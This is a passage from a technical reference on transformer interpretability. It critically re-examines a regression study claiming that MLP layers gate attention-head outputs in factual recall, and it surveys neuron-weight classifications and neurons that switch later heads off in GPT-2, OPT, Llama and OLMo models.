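Layer 11 shows that the coefficients only loosely constrain interpretation under the gating hypothesis. A positive coefficient on a helpful head in layer 9 is interpreted as the model selecting what it needs, while positive coefficients on unhelpful heads in layer 11 are interpreted as caution. Both interpretations may be correct, but a reader couldn't tell from the coefficients alone which heads carried the answer.

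### Other prompts, other models and later work

Lv and colleagues repeated parts of the study with different prompts. In one set, they moved the country in front of the word "capital", as in "Don't forget, X's capital is". L9H8 and L10H0 remained important, and the intercept of layer 10 had nearly the same cosine as before, 0.944. But after layer 9, the country's probability was only about 5%, compared with up to 50% with the original wording. The model now gave the word "located" a higher probability.

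Comparing these two prompt sets would have tested gating directly. L9H8 carries the same country in both, but the country stands out much less on the reordered prompts. If the MLP were responsible, the head's coefficient should be lower there. Lv and colleagues report no coefficients for the reordered prompts, and suggest that the new wording doesn't clearly indicate what kind of word should come next. Adding one or two worked examples before the prompt removed the difference.

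They also tested GPT-2 small on products and their developers, such as the iPhone and Apple. L10H0 was active again and L9H8 was not, which supports L9H8 being specific to countries. The step to the answer came earlier, in layer 8, where the intercept's projection had a cosine of 0.635 with the direction from product to developer.

GPT-2 medium and large gave similar results for the intercept. In the medium model, the capital overtakes the country at layer 15, and that layer's intercept also points most closely from country to capital, with a cosine of 0.661. The matching layer is better evidence than the cosine, since the model has 24 layers and a match by chance is unlikely. In the large model, the capital first edges ahead at layer 22, but the best-aligned intercept is at layer 27, with a cosine of 0.821. Lv and colleagues placed the step at layer 27 because the country's probability drops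 sharply there. This is reasonable, but it makes the test easier to pass.

In OPT-1.3B, a Meta model with 24 layers of 32 heads, the study found that some heads in layers 17 to 19 carry the country and that the final layer suppresses the capital. Llama-2-7B and its chat version, the only models in the study with gated MLPs, also have heads that carry the country. Their last MLP still lowers the capital's score, but the heads in their last layer raise it, unlike those in the smaller models.

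These tests extend the findings about heads that carry the country, the intercept and the last layer. They give much less support to the claim that MLPs amplify some heads and erase others, because Lv and colleagues report regression coefficients only for GPT-2 small on the country prompts. So a reader can't check whether the MLP after L19H15, the first influential head in OPT-1.3B, amplifies that head, or whether a gated MLP gives a clearer pattern.

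There is some evidence that heads and MLPs share the work differently in different model families. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared factual recall in 17 models. They added noise to the subject of a prompt to damage recall, then restored the original output of one attention or MLP module and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back. In GPT and Llama models, early MLPs mattered most at the last token of the subject. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention mattered more. Choe and colleagues treated all the heads in a layer as one unit and looked at the subject rather than the end of the prompt, so they didn't test the gating claim.

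DBLP, a computer science bibliography, lists the paper by Lv and colleagues only as a preprint. A short search found no peer-reviewed version, replication, or later study that reuses the regression, though one could exist.

*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more recent method that requires no fitting. It runs a Llama-type model normally and saves the normalisation scale factors, the gate activations and the other value that each neuron computes from the residual stream. It then passes one head's output at a time through the gated MLP with these values held fixed. This gives a contribution for each head on each prompt, whereas the regression gives one coefficient per head for the whole dataset.

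Holding the gate fixed replaces its curve with a straight line, so the heads' contributions add up only roughly to what the MLP computes. The method also measures these contributions at the hidden neurons, before the matrix that writes back to the residual stream. Showing whether the MLP amplified or erased a head's output would still require applying that matrix and comparing the result with what the head wrote.

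## Checking whether the fit shows gating

For every layer, Lv and colleagues publish the coefficients from all four cross-validation fits and a percentage error, which is enough to check much of the regression without running the model. The figures below were recalculated for this reference. They suggest that the fit is much less accurate than the published percentage errors imply, although L9H8's small positive coefficient holds up well.

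### How large the error is

The paper calculates the error of each layer's fit as

error = √MSE / ‖m‖ × 100%

where MSE is the mean squared error and ‖m‖ is the length of the MLP's output. For layer 9 this gives 1.56%. The trouble is that the two quantities may be on different scales. A vector's length comes from adding up the squares of all its entries, while a mean squared error normally averages them.

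Suppose all 768 entries of m are 1 and the fit misses each by 0.5. The fit is off by 50%, but √MSE is 0.5 and ‖m‖ is √768, or about 27.7, so the formula gives 1.8%. To correct for this, we multiply by √768. The corrected error is 43% in layer 9, 10% in layer 0, 27% in layer 10, and between 39% and 47% in the other layers.

This correction assumes that the MSE averages over the entries, which the paper doesn't specify. Averaging is the default in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, according to its manual page for *torch.nn.functional.mse_loss*.

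The training settings also suggest that Lv and colleagues averaged the squared errors over the entries rather than summing them, unless they rescaled the vectors first. Gradient descent diverges if the loss curves too steeply for the step size. With a learning rate η and momentum β, the curvature (second derivative) has to stay below 2(1 + β)/η, which is 796 for the paper's settings. If the loss summed the squared errors, its curvature along the incoming stream's coefficient would be twice the stream's average squared length, so the fit could converge only if the stream were shorter than about 20. But the published errors imply that the layer-10 MLP alone adds a vector about 110 long to the stream that enters layer 11. With an average, the stream could be up to about 550 long.

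The coefficients could be accurate despite the 43% error, since a regression can estimate a weak effect well from noisy data. But L9H8's amplification is small compared with that error. Even if L9H8's output were as long as the MLP's entire output, 0.08 times that output would be less than a fifth as long as the error.

### How much the average output explains

An error of 43% leaves about 19% of the MLP output's squared length unexplained. The fit accounts for the other 81%, but much of this may come from the intercept rather than the heads.

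The prompts differ only in the country and the opening words, so the MLP may write much the same vector every time. If its average output makes up 75% of the squared length, only 25% is variation between prompts. The fit leaves 19 of those 25 percentage points unexplained, so the heads and the incoming stream explain about a quarter of the variation. If the average makes up 50%, they explain about 63% of the variation. If it makes up 81%, they explain none of it, because a constant vector would fit equally well.

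The paper doesn't report how much the MLP's output varies, so any of these is possible. The simplest way to find out is to replace m with its average over the prompts, m̄, and repeat the tests that Lv and colleagues ran with the fitted output. If m̄ gave about the same KL divergence as the fit (0.21), the coefficients would contribute almost nothing to the match, while a much higher divergence, such as 2, would show that they matter.

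The model might do quite well with average MLP outputs, because L9H8 would still carry the country's name and some information about its capital, and the averages would still include the general push towards capitals. The nearly unchanged logit of the correct capital is weak evidence because this push raises every capital's logit, and an average over prompts can hide errors in opposite directions. It would be more informative to measure the difference between the correct capital's logit and those of the other 14 capitals on each prompt.

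A stricter control would use a separate average for each of the 15 openings. The fit would then have to predict how the MLP's output changes with the country, which is what matters for a head that carries the country's name.

### Trading a coefficient against the intercept

The intercept causes another problem when a head writes nearly the same vector on every prompt. Take a stream with two dimensions and a layer with two heads:

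| | Head A | Head B | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | (4, 0) | (0, 1) | (−2, 0.5) |
| Japan | (4, 0) | (0, 3) | (−2, 1.5) |

Head B's coefficient has to be 0.5, because the MLP's second entry is always half of what head B writes. Head A's coefficient could be anything:

| Head A's coefficient | Intercept | What the MLP seems to do to head A |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | (0, 0) | Erases half of its output |
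| 0 | (−2, 0) | Leaves it alone |
| 1 | (−6, 0) | Doubles it |

All three versions fit both prompts perfectly. Since head A never changes, the data can't show whether the MLP writes −2 in response to head A or would write it anyway.

In a real model, head A's output would vary a little, and the coefficient would depend on that small variation. Suppose head A writes 4.1 on the Japan prompt instead of 4. If the MLP's first entry on that prompt is −1.9, head A's coefficient is 1. If it is −2.1, the coefficient is −1. A difference of 0.2 in the MLP's output, which could be unrelated to head A, therefore changes the fitted effect from doubling head A's output to erasing it completely.

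L9H8 is fairly safe from this problem because its output changes with the country. The heads in layer 11 are more vulnerable because most of them attend mainly to the first token. If they write roughly the same vector on every prompt, the data barely determine how the regression splits the MLP's push towards common words between their coefficients and the intercept. The large positive coefficients and the intercept's alignment with common words, which Lv and colleagues treat as two signs that the MLP suppresses the answer, could then be parts of the same constant vector, divided rather arbitrarily.

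They report that the fit reached similar solutions from different starting values. This counts against an exact trade-off, because gradient descent would leave a completely undetermined coefficient at its starting value. But a coefficient that depends on a very small variation would also pass this test, even though its value would change with the prompts.

### Agreement between the four fits

Head 8 in layer 10 is the clearest case of such instability. Its coefficients in the four fits are −0.85, −0.33, −0.87 and −1.43. A coefficient of −0.33 means that the MLP leaves two-thirds of the head's output in the residual stream, while −1.43 means that it cancels the output and adds 43% of it with the opposite sign.

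Lv and colleagues consider the coefficients stable enough for a qualitative analysis. This is fair for most of them, since only six of the 144 head coefficients vary by more than 0.2 between fits. But all six are in layers 7 to 11, where the model retrieves the answer. One of them, the coefficient for head 5 in layer 11 (the clearest case of amplification in the last layer), ranges from 1.38 to 2.05, while the coefficient for head 8 in layer 9 barely changes.

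The heads' coefficients may also trade off against each other in the regression. Across the four fits, the more negative the coefficient of head 8 in layer 10 is, the less negative those of heads 4 and 9 are. We would expect this if the heads' outputs partly vary together, because the regression could then attribute the same part of the MLP's output to one head or another. With only four fits, though, the pattern could be a coincidence.

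Agreement between the fits is also easier to achieve than it sounds, because any two fits share two-thirds of their data. If Lv and colleagues divided the prompts at random, nearly every country and every opening would appear in the data for all four fits. The validation prompts would then contain new combinations of opening and country, such as "Keep in mind, the capital of Greece is", but hardly any new countries or openings.

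The number of prompts also overstates the variety in the data. If the country and the opening each shifted the vectors separately, the vectors for the 225 prompts would vary in only 28 independent ways (14 for the countries and 14 for the openings). Holding out whole countries, and then whole openings, would better test whether a coefficient describes the MLP or just this set of prompts.

### Damping and the second important head

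The MLP could be weakening everything rather than selecting, even if the coefficients were perfectly stable. This is clearest in layers 1 and 2, where every coefficient is negative. Across the whole model, 117 of the 144 head coefficients are negative on average, and the incoming stream's coefficient is negative in layers 0 to 8.

Lv and colleagues offer an idea that would explain this pattern without any gating. They suggest that a module that wants to move the stream from x to a target y does best to write y − x, since its output is added to what is already there. Suppose an MLP goes part of the way by writing k(y − r_mid). In terms of the layer's sum, this is

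m = ky − k r_pre − k a_1 − … − k a_H

If y is the same on every prompt, the regression gives a coefficient of −k to every head and to the incoming stream, and an intercept of ky. With k = 0.3, the MLP would remove 30% of each head's output, and the intercept would point to the target. The fit would then have both features that the paper takes as signs of a working mechanism, erased heads and a meaningful intercept, even though the MLP treats all heads alike.

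The real coefficients are less even than this. In layer 1, they range from about −0.24 to −0.77 for the heads, and the coefficient for the incoming stream is −0.15. So either the damping is uneven or some selection happens on top of it. One could test whether the differences between heads matter by refitting the regression with a single coefficient shared by all twelve heads. If this version predicts held-out outputs nearly as well, there is little evidence of selection. Later measurements of cancellation on ordinary text give a better idea of how much damping to expect.

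L10H0, the other head that carries the country's name, is a good test of whether a coefficient's sign means anything. Its coefficient is between −0.07 and −0.08 in all four fits, so the negative sign is unlikely to be noise. If negative coefficients mean erasure, the MLP slightly erases one of the two most useful heads in the model. If damping is the baseline, the MLP weakens L10H0 less than most heads in the layer. I think the second reading is better, but it requires a weaker claim, that the MLP weakens some heads less than others and doesn't necessarily amplify the useful ones.

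L9H8 ranks first by coefficient in its layer, and L10H0 ranks fourth in its own. If the ranks were random, their sum would be five or less about 7% of the time. This result is suggestive at best, especially since the comparison was chosen after seeing the coefficients. A proper test would first rank all the heads by their path-patching effects, then check whether the more useful heads in each layer have higher coefficients.

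### One coefficient for every prompt

The regression fits one coefficient per head across all 225 prompts, so it can't show whether the MLP's response to a head varies with the input, as gating requires.

A better fit would count against gating on these prompts, because a single coefficient would fit badly if the MLP amplified a head on some prompts and erased it on others. Some of the 43% error could therefore come from conditional gating, but the error also includes everything else the MLP does that the regression can't describe.

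One way to look for it is to fit the regression to several tasks together:

m ≈ b_t + Σ (w_h + u_h,t) a_h + (w_r + u_r,t) r_pre

Here t is the task, w_h is a head's shared coefficient, and u_h,t is how much its coefficient differs from w_h on that task (the u values for each head sum to zero across tasks). Each task needs its own intercept, b_t, because a change in the constant push, such as one towards companies instead of capitals, could otherwise distort the head coefficients. The first version of the model sets every u to zero, and the second lets them vary. If the MLP gates heads by task, the second version should predict held-out prompts better, and some heads' coefficients should differ more between tasks than between fits.

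The comparison works only for heads that write something on both tasks, such as L10H0. L9H8 is inactive for products, so its coefficient there would be close to meaningless.

Prompts with worked examples would allow an even closer comparison. When Lv and colleagues added one or two examples, such as another country and its capital, the right country and capital became noticeable in layer 8 rather than layer 9. They attribute this to two heads. L8H11 moves the country's name to the last position, and L8H6 attends to the capital in the example. On prompts without examples, L8H11 has a coefficient between −0.12 and −0.13. If the MLP gates this head, its coefficient should rise when the examples make the head's output useful. If attention does the selecting, L8H11 should write more while its coefficient stays about the same.

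OPT-1.3B has two heads that would suit the same test, L17H8 and L18H7. Both carry the country's name, but without examples in the prompt, their effect on the name's probability shrinks within the same layer. With examples, the heads become more active and the capital emerges earlier. The MLPs in those layers could be erasing the heads' outputs only when there are no examples, or other heads could be responsible. Fitting the regression to both sets of prompts would help distinguish these explanations.

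One could also estimate a coefficient for each head on each prompt by subtracting the dataset averages from the MLP's output, the heads' outputs and the incoming stream, then fitting the 13 coefficients to the 768 entries of a single prompt. The estimates would be noisy for heads whose outputs stay close to their averages. But if L9H8's coefficient were consistently higher on one wording than on another, this would be much closer to gating than anything the pooled fit can show.

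### What the intercept adds to the case

The best support for the regression comes from experiments that use the intercept to change the model's predictions. In GPT-2 small, subtracting the last layer's intercept makes the right capital more likely. Lv and colleagues report that this also works on the product prompts and in OPT-1.3B and both Llama-2 models. When they moved the country in front of "capital", the last layer's intercept in GPT-2 small still pointed towards common words, though the cosine fell from 0.933 to 0.89. An artifact of the fitting procedure would probably not behave so consistently.

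These results show that the MLP writes a constant vector that affects the answer. Subtracting the MLP's average output requires no regression, so the results would support the regression more directly if subtracting the intercept worked better. The two vectors differ by the fitted multiples of the average head outputs and the average incoming stream, so comparing the effects of subtracting each would show whether the coefficients help isolate something useful.

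The intercept's direction is also harder to interpret in other models. In layer 19 of Llama-2-7B, it points from the country to the capital with a cosine of 0.88, yet this is the layer where the country's probability first rises sharply. Lv and colleagues say that the MLP is already pushing the output towards the capital there, and that the country's probability falls in layer 22. This could be right, but it means that a well-aligned intercept doesn't predict which token will gain probability in its layer.

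In OPT-1.3B, they studied the prompt "Therefore, it is correct to state that the capital of England is". The intercept of layer 20 barely aligned with the direction from "England" to "London" (cosine 0.1), but it pointed towards "not" (0.778). They concluded that the MLP replaces "England" with "not", a safe word, and that "London" becomes more likely as a by-product. But the published probabilities don't match this account. "Not" rises from 1.32% to 4.97%, but "England" also rises, from 67.40% to 74.40%, and "London" falls from 4.17% to 3.21%. Either the text or the table must contain a mistake.

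Lv and colleagues acknowledge that each MLP must be interpreted case by case. That makes the method useful for exploring a model but less useful for testing a hypothesis, because a researcher can choose the target word after seeing where the intercept points. A random direction in the plane would reach a cosine of at least 0.778 with any given target about 22% of the time, and a model has tens of thousands of possible targets.

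### Controls for a new study

A new study could run all of the following controls with the same recordings of head and MLP outputs, plus recordings from a few more tasks. The controls test whether the coefficients are accurate and whether they differ between heads. Finding out whether the MLP responds to a head still requires changing that head's output in the MLP's input.

| Control | How to run it | What gating predicts |
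|---|---|---|
| Relative error | Divide the length of the error by the length of m − m̄ on held-out prompts | A ratio well below 1 |
| Average output | Replace m with m̄, first overall and then separately for each opening | A clearly larger KL divergence than with the fitted output |
| New countries and openings | Hold out whole countries, then whole openings | Similar coefficients and errors |
| Variation in head outputs | Measure how much each head varies, and how closely it varies with the others | Enough separate variation in the heads that the MLP seems to amplify or erase |
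| Shuffled head | Shuffle one head's outputs between prompts and fit again, many times | A real coefficient outside the range of the shuffled ones |
| Shared coefficient | Use one coefficient for all heads in the layer | Worse predictions than with separate coefficients |
| Ranking in advance | Rank the heads by path patching before fitting | Higher coefficients for the more useful heads in each layer |
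| Several tasks | Let each head's coefficient differ between tasks | Differences larger than those between fits, for heads active on both tasks |
| Known coefficients | Build an artificial MLP output from chosen coefficients plus realistic noise, then fit it | Not a test of gating, but the fit should recover the chosen values |

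## Reading the weights for neurons that amplify or erase

The regression describes how an MLP's output varied over 225 prompts. Another test needs no prompts because it compares the direction each neuron reads with the direction it writes, which are both fixed once training ends. A neuron that writes along its input direction strengthens the signal that made it fire, and one that writes in the opposite direction weakens that signal.

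Elhage and colleagues first raised the idea in 2021, when they remarked that neurons with opposed input and output weights might be deleting information. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues measured these weights in GPT-2 but listed the results among their unexplained findings. Gerstner and Schütze then classified every neuron in 12 models by comparing its input and output weights.

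### A plain neuron at +0.8 and −0.8

Suppose a neuron has input direction (1, 0) and output direction (0.8, 0.6). Both have length 1, so their cosine is 0.8. The neuron uses ReLU and has no bias. If the residual stream is (2, 0), the neuron's activation is 2 and it writes (1.6, 1.2), so the stream becomes (3.6, 1.2). The first coordinate has grown by 80%, and the second has gone from 0 to 1.2.

With an output direction of (−0.8, 0.6), the cosine is −0.8. The neuron now writes (−1.6, 1.2) and the stream becomes (0.4, 1.2), so the neuron removes 80% of the component it read. In both cases, a stream of (−2, 0) would pass through unchanged because the neuron wouldn't fire.

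The cosine doesn't show how strong the effect is. If the second neuron's output vector had a length of 0.1, its cosine would still be −0.8, but it would remove only 8%. A neuron with a cosine of 0.8 also isn't a pure amplifier, since only 64% of its output's squared length lies along the direction it reads. Gurnee and colleagues found that cosines range from roughly −0.8 to 0.8 in retrained versions of GPT-2 small and medium, and in Pythia-160M.

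They also found that the cosine is related to how often a neuron fires. Across 100 million tokens of varied text, almost all the neurons that fired very frequently had input and output weights pointing in nearly opposite directions. Most of these neurons were in the first quarter of the model's layers.

This looks more like damping than gating. Suppose a head's output points in a random direction in a 768-dimensional stream. A single active neuron with a cosine of −0.8 and weights of length 1 removes, on average, 0.8/768 of it, or about 0.1% (if layer normalisation divides by 1). A thousand such neurons with different input directions would together remove roughly all of it, whichever head it came from. The first quarter of GPT-2 small is layers 0 to 2, and Lv and colleagues' regression gave every head in layers 1 and 2 a negative coefficient. Frequently active neurons that write against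 their input would produce that pattern without distinguishing between heads. The match is only suggestive, because Lv and colleagues used OpenAI's original model, not the retrained versions.

### Why a gated neuron has more cases

A gated neuron has three weight vectors: a gate vector, a linear input vector and an output vector. In most recent models it multiplies its output vector by

Swish(gate reading) × linear reading

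where each reading is the dot product of the normalised stream with that vector, and Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU.

Suppose the linear input vector is (1, 0, 0), the output vector is (−0.8, 0.6, 0), and the gate reads the third coordinate, which represents some feature of the context. When the gate reading is 1, Swish gives 0.73. If the first coordinate is also 1, the neuron writes −0.58 along it and leaves 0.42. If the first coordinate is −1, the neuron writes +0.58 and leaves −0.42. Unlike the plain neuron, it shrinks the coordinate whatever its sign. When the gate reading is −5, Swish gives about −0.03 and the neuron does almost nothing. When the gate reading is slightly below zero, the neuron weakly amplifies the coordinate instead of shrinking it.

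Gerstner and Schütze sort gated neurons by two cosines, one between the linear input and output vectors and one between the gate and output vectors. The sign of the second doesn't matter, because flipping both the linear input and output vectors reverses it without changing the neuron's behaviour. They count a cosine as clearly nonzero if its absolute value exceeds 0.5, which gives six classes. The shares below come from their counts for OLMo-7B, an open model with 352,256 MLP neurons.

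| Class | Input–output cosine | Gate–output cosine, ignoring sign | Typical effect | Share in OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 | Strengthens the one direction it reads | 0.07% |
| Conditional enrichment | Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 | Strengthens a direction if the gate's condition holds | 34.7% |
| Depletion | Below −0.5 | Above 0.5 | Weakens the one direction it reads | 0.24% |
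| Conditional depletion | Below −0.5 | Below 0.5 | Weakens a direction if the gate's condition holds | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | Near zero | Above 0.5 | Adds or removes the gate's direction, depending on the linear reading | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | Near zero | Below 0.5 | Writes a direction it doesn't read | 54.6% |

These cosines are far too large to be due to chance, since two unrelated vectors in OLMo-7B's 4,096-dimensional stream typically have a cosine of about ±0.016. But a neuron can count as enriching at a cosine of 0.5, where only a quarter of its output's squared length lies along its linear input vector. "Enrichment" therefore includes neurons that mostly write something new but related, which Gerstner and Schütze had in mind when they chose the word.

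### Amplifying early, erasing late

The 12 models come from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families and have 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. In all of them, the median input–output cosine is positive in the earlier layers and negative at the end. Conditional enrichment neurons dominate the early-middle layers.

In Llama-3.2-3B, which is typical, about 25% of neurons write along or against a direction they read, rising to as much as 50% in layers 7 to 11 (of 28). More than 80% of these neurons are conditional enrichment neurons. The late layers have fewer neurons that write along or against a direction they read, and these often belong to the proportional change or depletion classes.

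Some models depart from this pattern. In Yi-6B, conditional enrichment neurons make up 68% of the first layer, then almost disappear, then return at around 25% in layers 11 to 17. In OLMo-1B, which has 16 layers, conditional depletion neurons appear just after the layers with many enrichment neurons and reach 17% of layer 9.

In OLMo-7B, neurons in the two enrichment classes outnumber those in the two depletion classes by about nine to one, but most of the head coefficients in the regression on GPT-2 small were negative. These are different models, and Gerstner and Schütze point out that GPT-2 has most of its depletion neurons in the earlier layers, the reverse of the gated models. A neuron count also ignores how large the neurons' weights are and how often they fire. Still, the contrast is a reason not to assume that a current model would also have mostly negative coefficients.

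Gerstner and Schütze suggest that factual recall explains the early wave. Geva and colleagues proposed in 2023 that early layers enrich the representation of a subject such as "Ireland" with related attributes, and later layers pick out the one needed to complete the prompt. A neuron that reads "Ireland" and writes something similar but not identical would suit the first step. Depletion neurons in the last layers might then remove attributes that aren't needed to predict the next token. Gerstner and Schütze planned to test this hypothesis by ablation.

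If they are right, the most common kind of amplifying neuron has little to do with gating heads. It would add facts about the subject, often at the subject's own position, whereas the MLPs in Lv and colleagues' account scale what heads bring to the end of the prompt. The late depletion neurons are better placed to do that scaling, but there are far fewer of them.

Individual neurons can also behave differently from what their class suggests. Neuron 10900 in layer 29 of OLMo-7B belongs to the conditional depletion class, but it promotes the word "these". It fires when "these" is absent from the stream and words such as "today" or "nowadays" are likely, which suits the phrase "these days". Both of its input vectors point away from "these", and its output opposes that direction, which promotes the word. Its gate–output cosine is −0.4992, and a value 0.001 further from zero would put it in the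 plain depletion class.

This neuron is also an example of what Gerstner and Schütze call double checking. Two perpendicular vectors can both be close to a third, as (1, 0) and (0, 1) are to (1, 1), each with a cosine of 0.71. A neuron's gate and linear input vectors can therefore look unrelated but both respond to the same concept, which makes the neuron more selective about when it fires.

Conditional neurons are the most promising candidates for gating because the gate could read the context while the other input reads a head's output. But an unrelated gate vector isn't enough to establish this, because the neuron may be double checking, with both inputs detecting the same word regardless of context. Telling the two apart would require varying the supposed context feature while holding the concept fixed.

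### A cosine of zero can still favour one head

The input–output cosine compares a neuron with itself and leaves heads out. To bring them in, multiply how strongly the neuron reads a head's output by how strongly it writes along it. While the neuron is well above its threshold, its contribution to the response coefficient c_h is

(w_in · a_h)(w_out · a_h) / ‖a_h‖²

for a plain neuron with input vector w_in and output vector w_out, again leaving aside the divisor of the layer normalisation.

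This number can have the opposite sign from the cosine. The neuron with cosine +0.8 reads (1, 0) and writes (0.8, 0.6). If a head writes (1, −2), the neuron's reading is 1 and its output has a dot product of −0.4 with the head's output. Dividing by the squared length of the head's output, 5, gives −0.08, so this enrichment neuron slightly weakens the head's output.

A neuron whose read and write directions have a cosine of zero can even amplify one head's output while erasing another's. Suppose one reads along (0.71, 0.71) and writes along (0.71, −0.71). If head A writes (1, 0) and head B writes (0, 1), the stream is (1, 1). The neuron reads 1.41 and adds (1, −1), which doubles head A's output and removes head B's, leaving (2, 0).

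A classification by cosine would put this neuron in the orthogonal output class, along with more than half of OLMo-7B's neurons. Nobody seems to have counted how many neurons in that class work this way on real heads. But the example means that the gating hypothesis could be true even if enrichment and depletion neurons were scarce. An abundance of them wouldn't support the hypothesis either. The product above is a better test because it uses the actual head outputs.

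Real neurons may well combine directions in this way. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) represents a neuron's weights as several "channels" and compares them with the neuron's activity on 2 million tokens in Gemma and Llama models. If a neuron reads several directions, a single cosine averages over how it treats them all.

In the first layer, the weights determine most of the link between a head and a neuron. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) gives a formula that passes each token's embedding through the head's value and output matrices, then takes the dot product with the neuron's input vector. The result is a fixed number for each token at each position. The head's contribution to the neuron is the attention-weighted average of these numbers, divided by the layer-normalisation scale, so only the attention pattern and the scale depend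 on the rest of the prompt. In later layers the numbers are no longer fixed, because earlier layers have changed what is stored at each position.

### Heads that fire particular neurons

For deeper layers, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, ran the model and measured which heads made particular neurons fire. They studied next-token neurons, whose output vectors point strongly towards one token and so raise its score. In GPT-2 large, they took the 40 clearest examples of these neurons from each of the last five layers.

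For each neuron, they searched 10,000 text samples for the 20 that activated it most. They then took the dot product of every head's output with the neuron's input vector, and counted a head as active if the result was more than two standard deviations above the average. They kept the heads that were active on between a quarter and three quarters of the 20 samples, because a head that is active on only some samples might be responding to a specific context.

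One head drives the "as" neuron in phrases like "as early as" and "as high as" but not in "such as" or "so long as". A neuron for the word "number" has two such heads, one active for rankings ("debuted at number one") and the other for identification numbers ("passport number").

To check these patterns at scale, Neo and colleagues had GPT-4 describe when each head was active, then predict from the description alone whether the head would be active on ten new samples. The average score was 0.575, compared with about 0.5 for random guessing, so the typical description was only slightly informative, though some heads scored much higher.

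Neo and colleagues also set individual heads to zero. The probability of the neuron's token fell more on samples where the head was active than on samples where it wasn't, and the difference was statistically significant in GPT-2 small, medium and large (p-values from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻²³). But the falls were small compared with the original probabilities. They suggest that other heads may already have the same effect or may compensate after the ablation. Zeroing a head also removes every other effect it has, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the fall passed through the neuron. Path patching from the head to that neuron would measure this.

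This is good evidence that MLP neurons respond to particular heads in particular contexts, but the heads do the selecting. The "number" neuron writes the same vector whether the ranking head or the identification head activates it. It responds to a head's signal by promoting a token. Neo and colleagues didn't measure whether the vector it writes also lies along the head's own output, as amplification requires.

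The heads also don't have to be in the neuron's own layer. The "number" neuron is in layer 31. GPT-2 large has 20 heads per layer, so if the paper's head indices run layer by layer, the ranking head is in layer 25 and the identification head is in layer 27. In the gating hypothesis, however, the MLP acts on heads whose outputs have just been added.

A head can also control a gated neuron by opening and closing its gate. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) examines how a model chooses between singular and plural verbs, and traces the output of one head in layer 13 to neurons in layers 16 and 17. For neuron 1138 in layer 17, the dot product of the head's output with the gate vector is negative when the subject is singular, so the neuron stays off, and positive when the subject is plural, so the neuron fires. The head's output has a negative dot product with the linear input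 vector, so the neuron subtracts its output vector when it fires.

All this work assumes that a neuron's input weights are the direction that drives it, even when other layers lie in between. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) tests this by adding a vector to the residual stream at layer 8 along the input weights of a neuron in layer 10. The neuron's activation rose by 24 standard deviations, and the token it writes, "around", moved from rank 1,116 to rank 32. With the neuron ablated, the same vector moved the token only from 981 to 869, so about 90% of the effect went through that neuron. Across twelve neurons, the average share was 86%, compared with 55% when the direction was estimated from activations. Input weights are therefore a reliable guide to what drives a neuron, at least for an artificial vector built to match them. An attention head's output will usually match them less closely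 and reach many neurons at once.

### Neurons that switch later heads off

Gurnee and colleagues found a mechanism that comes closer to gating a particular head. It relies on the first token of the text, where heads often place their attention when they have little to contribute. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) cites a measurement in which the first token receives almost 80% of all attention in the largest Llama 3 model.

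The first token's contribution to a head's output is the same on every prompt and usually small. In the retrained GPT-2 medium, the median head writes a vector 19.4 times shorter for the first token than for an average other token. When the first token gets more attention, the other tokens get less, so the head's output shrinks.

Suppose a head gives half of its attention to the first token and half to the rest of the text. If something raises the first token's attention score by 2, its share becomes e²/(e² + 1), or 88%. The rest of the text drops from 50% to 12%, so the head's useful output falls to about a quarter of its previous strength. The other tokens keep the same proportions relative to each other, so the useful output shrinks but its direction doesn't change.

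An MLP neuron in an earlier layer can cause this by writing to the stream that the head reads. The head multiplies the stream by its query matrix W_Q and compares the result with the first token's key, k_first. Adding the neuron's output vector to the stream therefore changes the first token's score in proportion to

w_out · (W_Qᵀ k_first)

Gurnee and colleagues calculated this for every pair of neuron and head in the model, with w_out scaled to length 1, and compared the results with random directions. A large positive value suggests that the neuron turns the head down, and a large negative value suggests that it turns the head up. The value is only a heuristic, because a neuron that raised the attention scores of all tokens equally would also get a high value, even though the softmax would cancel its effect.

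They therefore tested some of the pairs by path ablation. For neuron 3594 in layer 4 and head 0 in layer 5, they deleted the neuron's contribution from that head's input alone, one token position at a time, for a random sample of tokens in the second half of each text. When the neuron had been active, deleting its contribution reduced the head's attention to the first token and increased the norm of the head's output. Gurnee and colleagues plot these changes token by token but give no average size. They show five more pairs in the same way, including three neurons in layer 14 that all act on one head in layer 15.

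This mechanism fits the definition of gating better than any other in this section. It multiplies the head's output by a factor that depends on the input, and it can target one head because every head has its own query matrix and its own key for the first token. An MLP can't distinguish which head wrote a given direction, but that isn't a problem here because the neuron acts before the head writes anything.

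For the same reason, this can't be the mechanism Lv and colleagues describe, in which the MLP acts on outputs that are already in the sum. These neurons shrink some of the terms before the layer adds them. This mechanism would still help to answer the original question of how a model selects from a sum with equal weights. However, the ablations show only that the length of a head's output changes, not that the predicted next token does.

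In the closest thing to a replication, Gerstner and Schütze calculated the same score for OLMo-7B from its weights alone. They scaled both vectors to length 1, which made the score a cosine, and set a strict cutoff of 0.71. Only 21 of the 352,256 neurons passed, and 17 of those were depletion neurons. Judging by a rule of thumb for the usual sign of each neuron's activation, all 21 reduce the heads' outputs.

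At least one of them is not very selective. Neuron 9996 in layer 30 passes the cutoff for 15 of the 32 heads in layer 31, so it would act more like a volume control for much of the layer than a switch for one head. Another neuron, in layer 29, passes the cutoff for four heads in layer 30. Gerstner and Schütze did not ablate these neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that, in five GPT-2 models, ablating neurons that recur across separately trained models significantly increases the loss. But that result covers recurring neurons regardless of their function, so it can't confirm that neurons switch heads.

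### What decides whether a neuron fires

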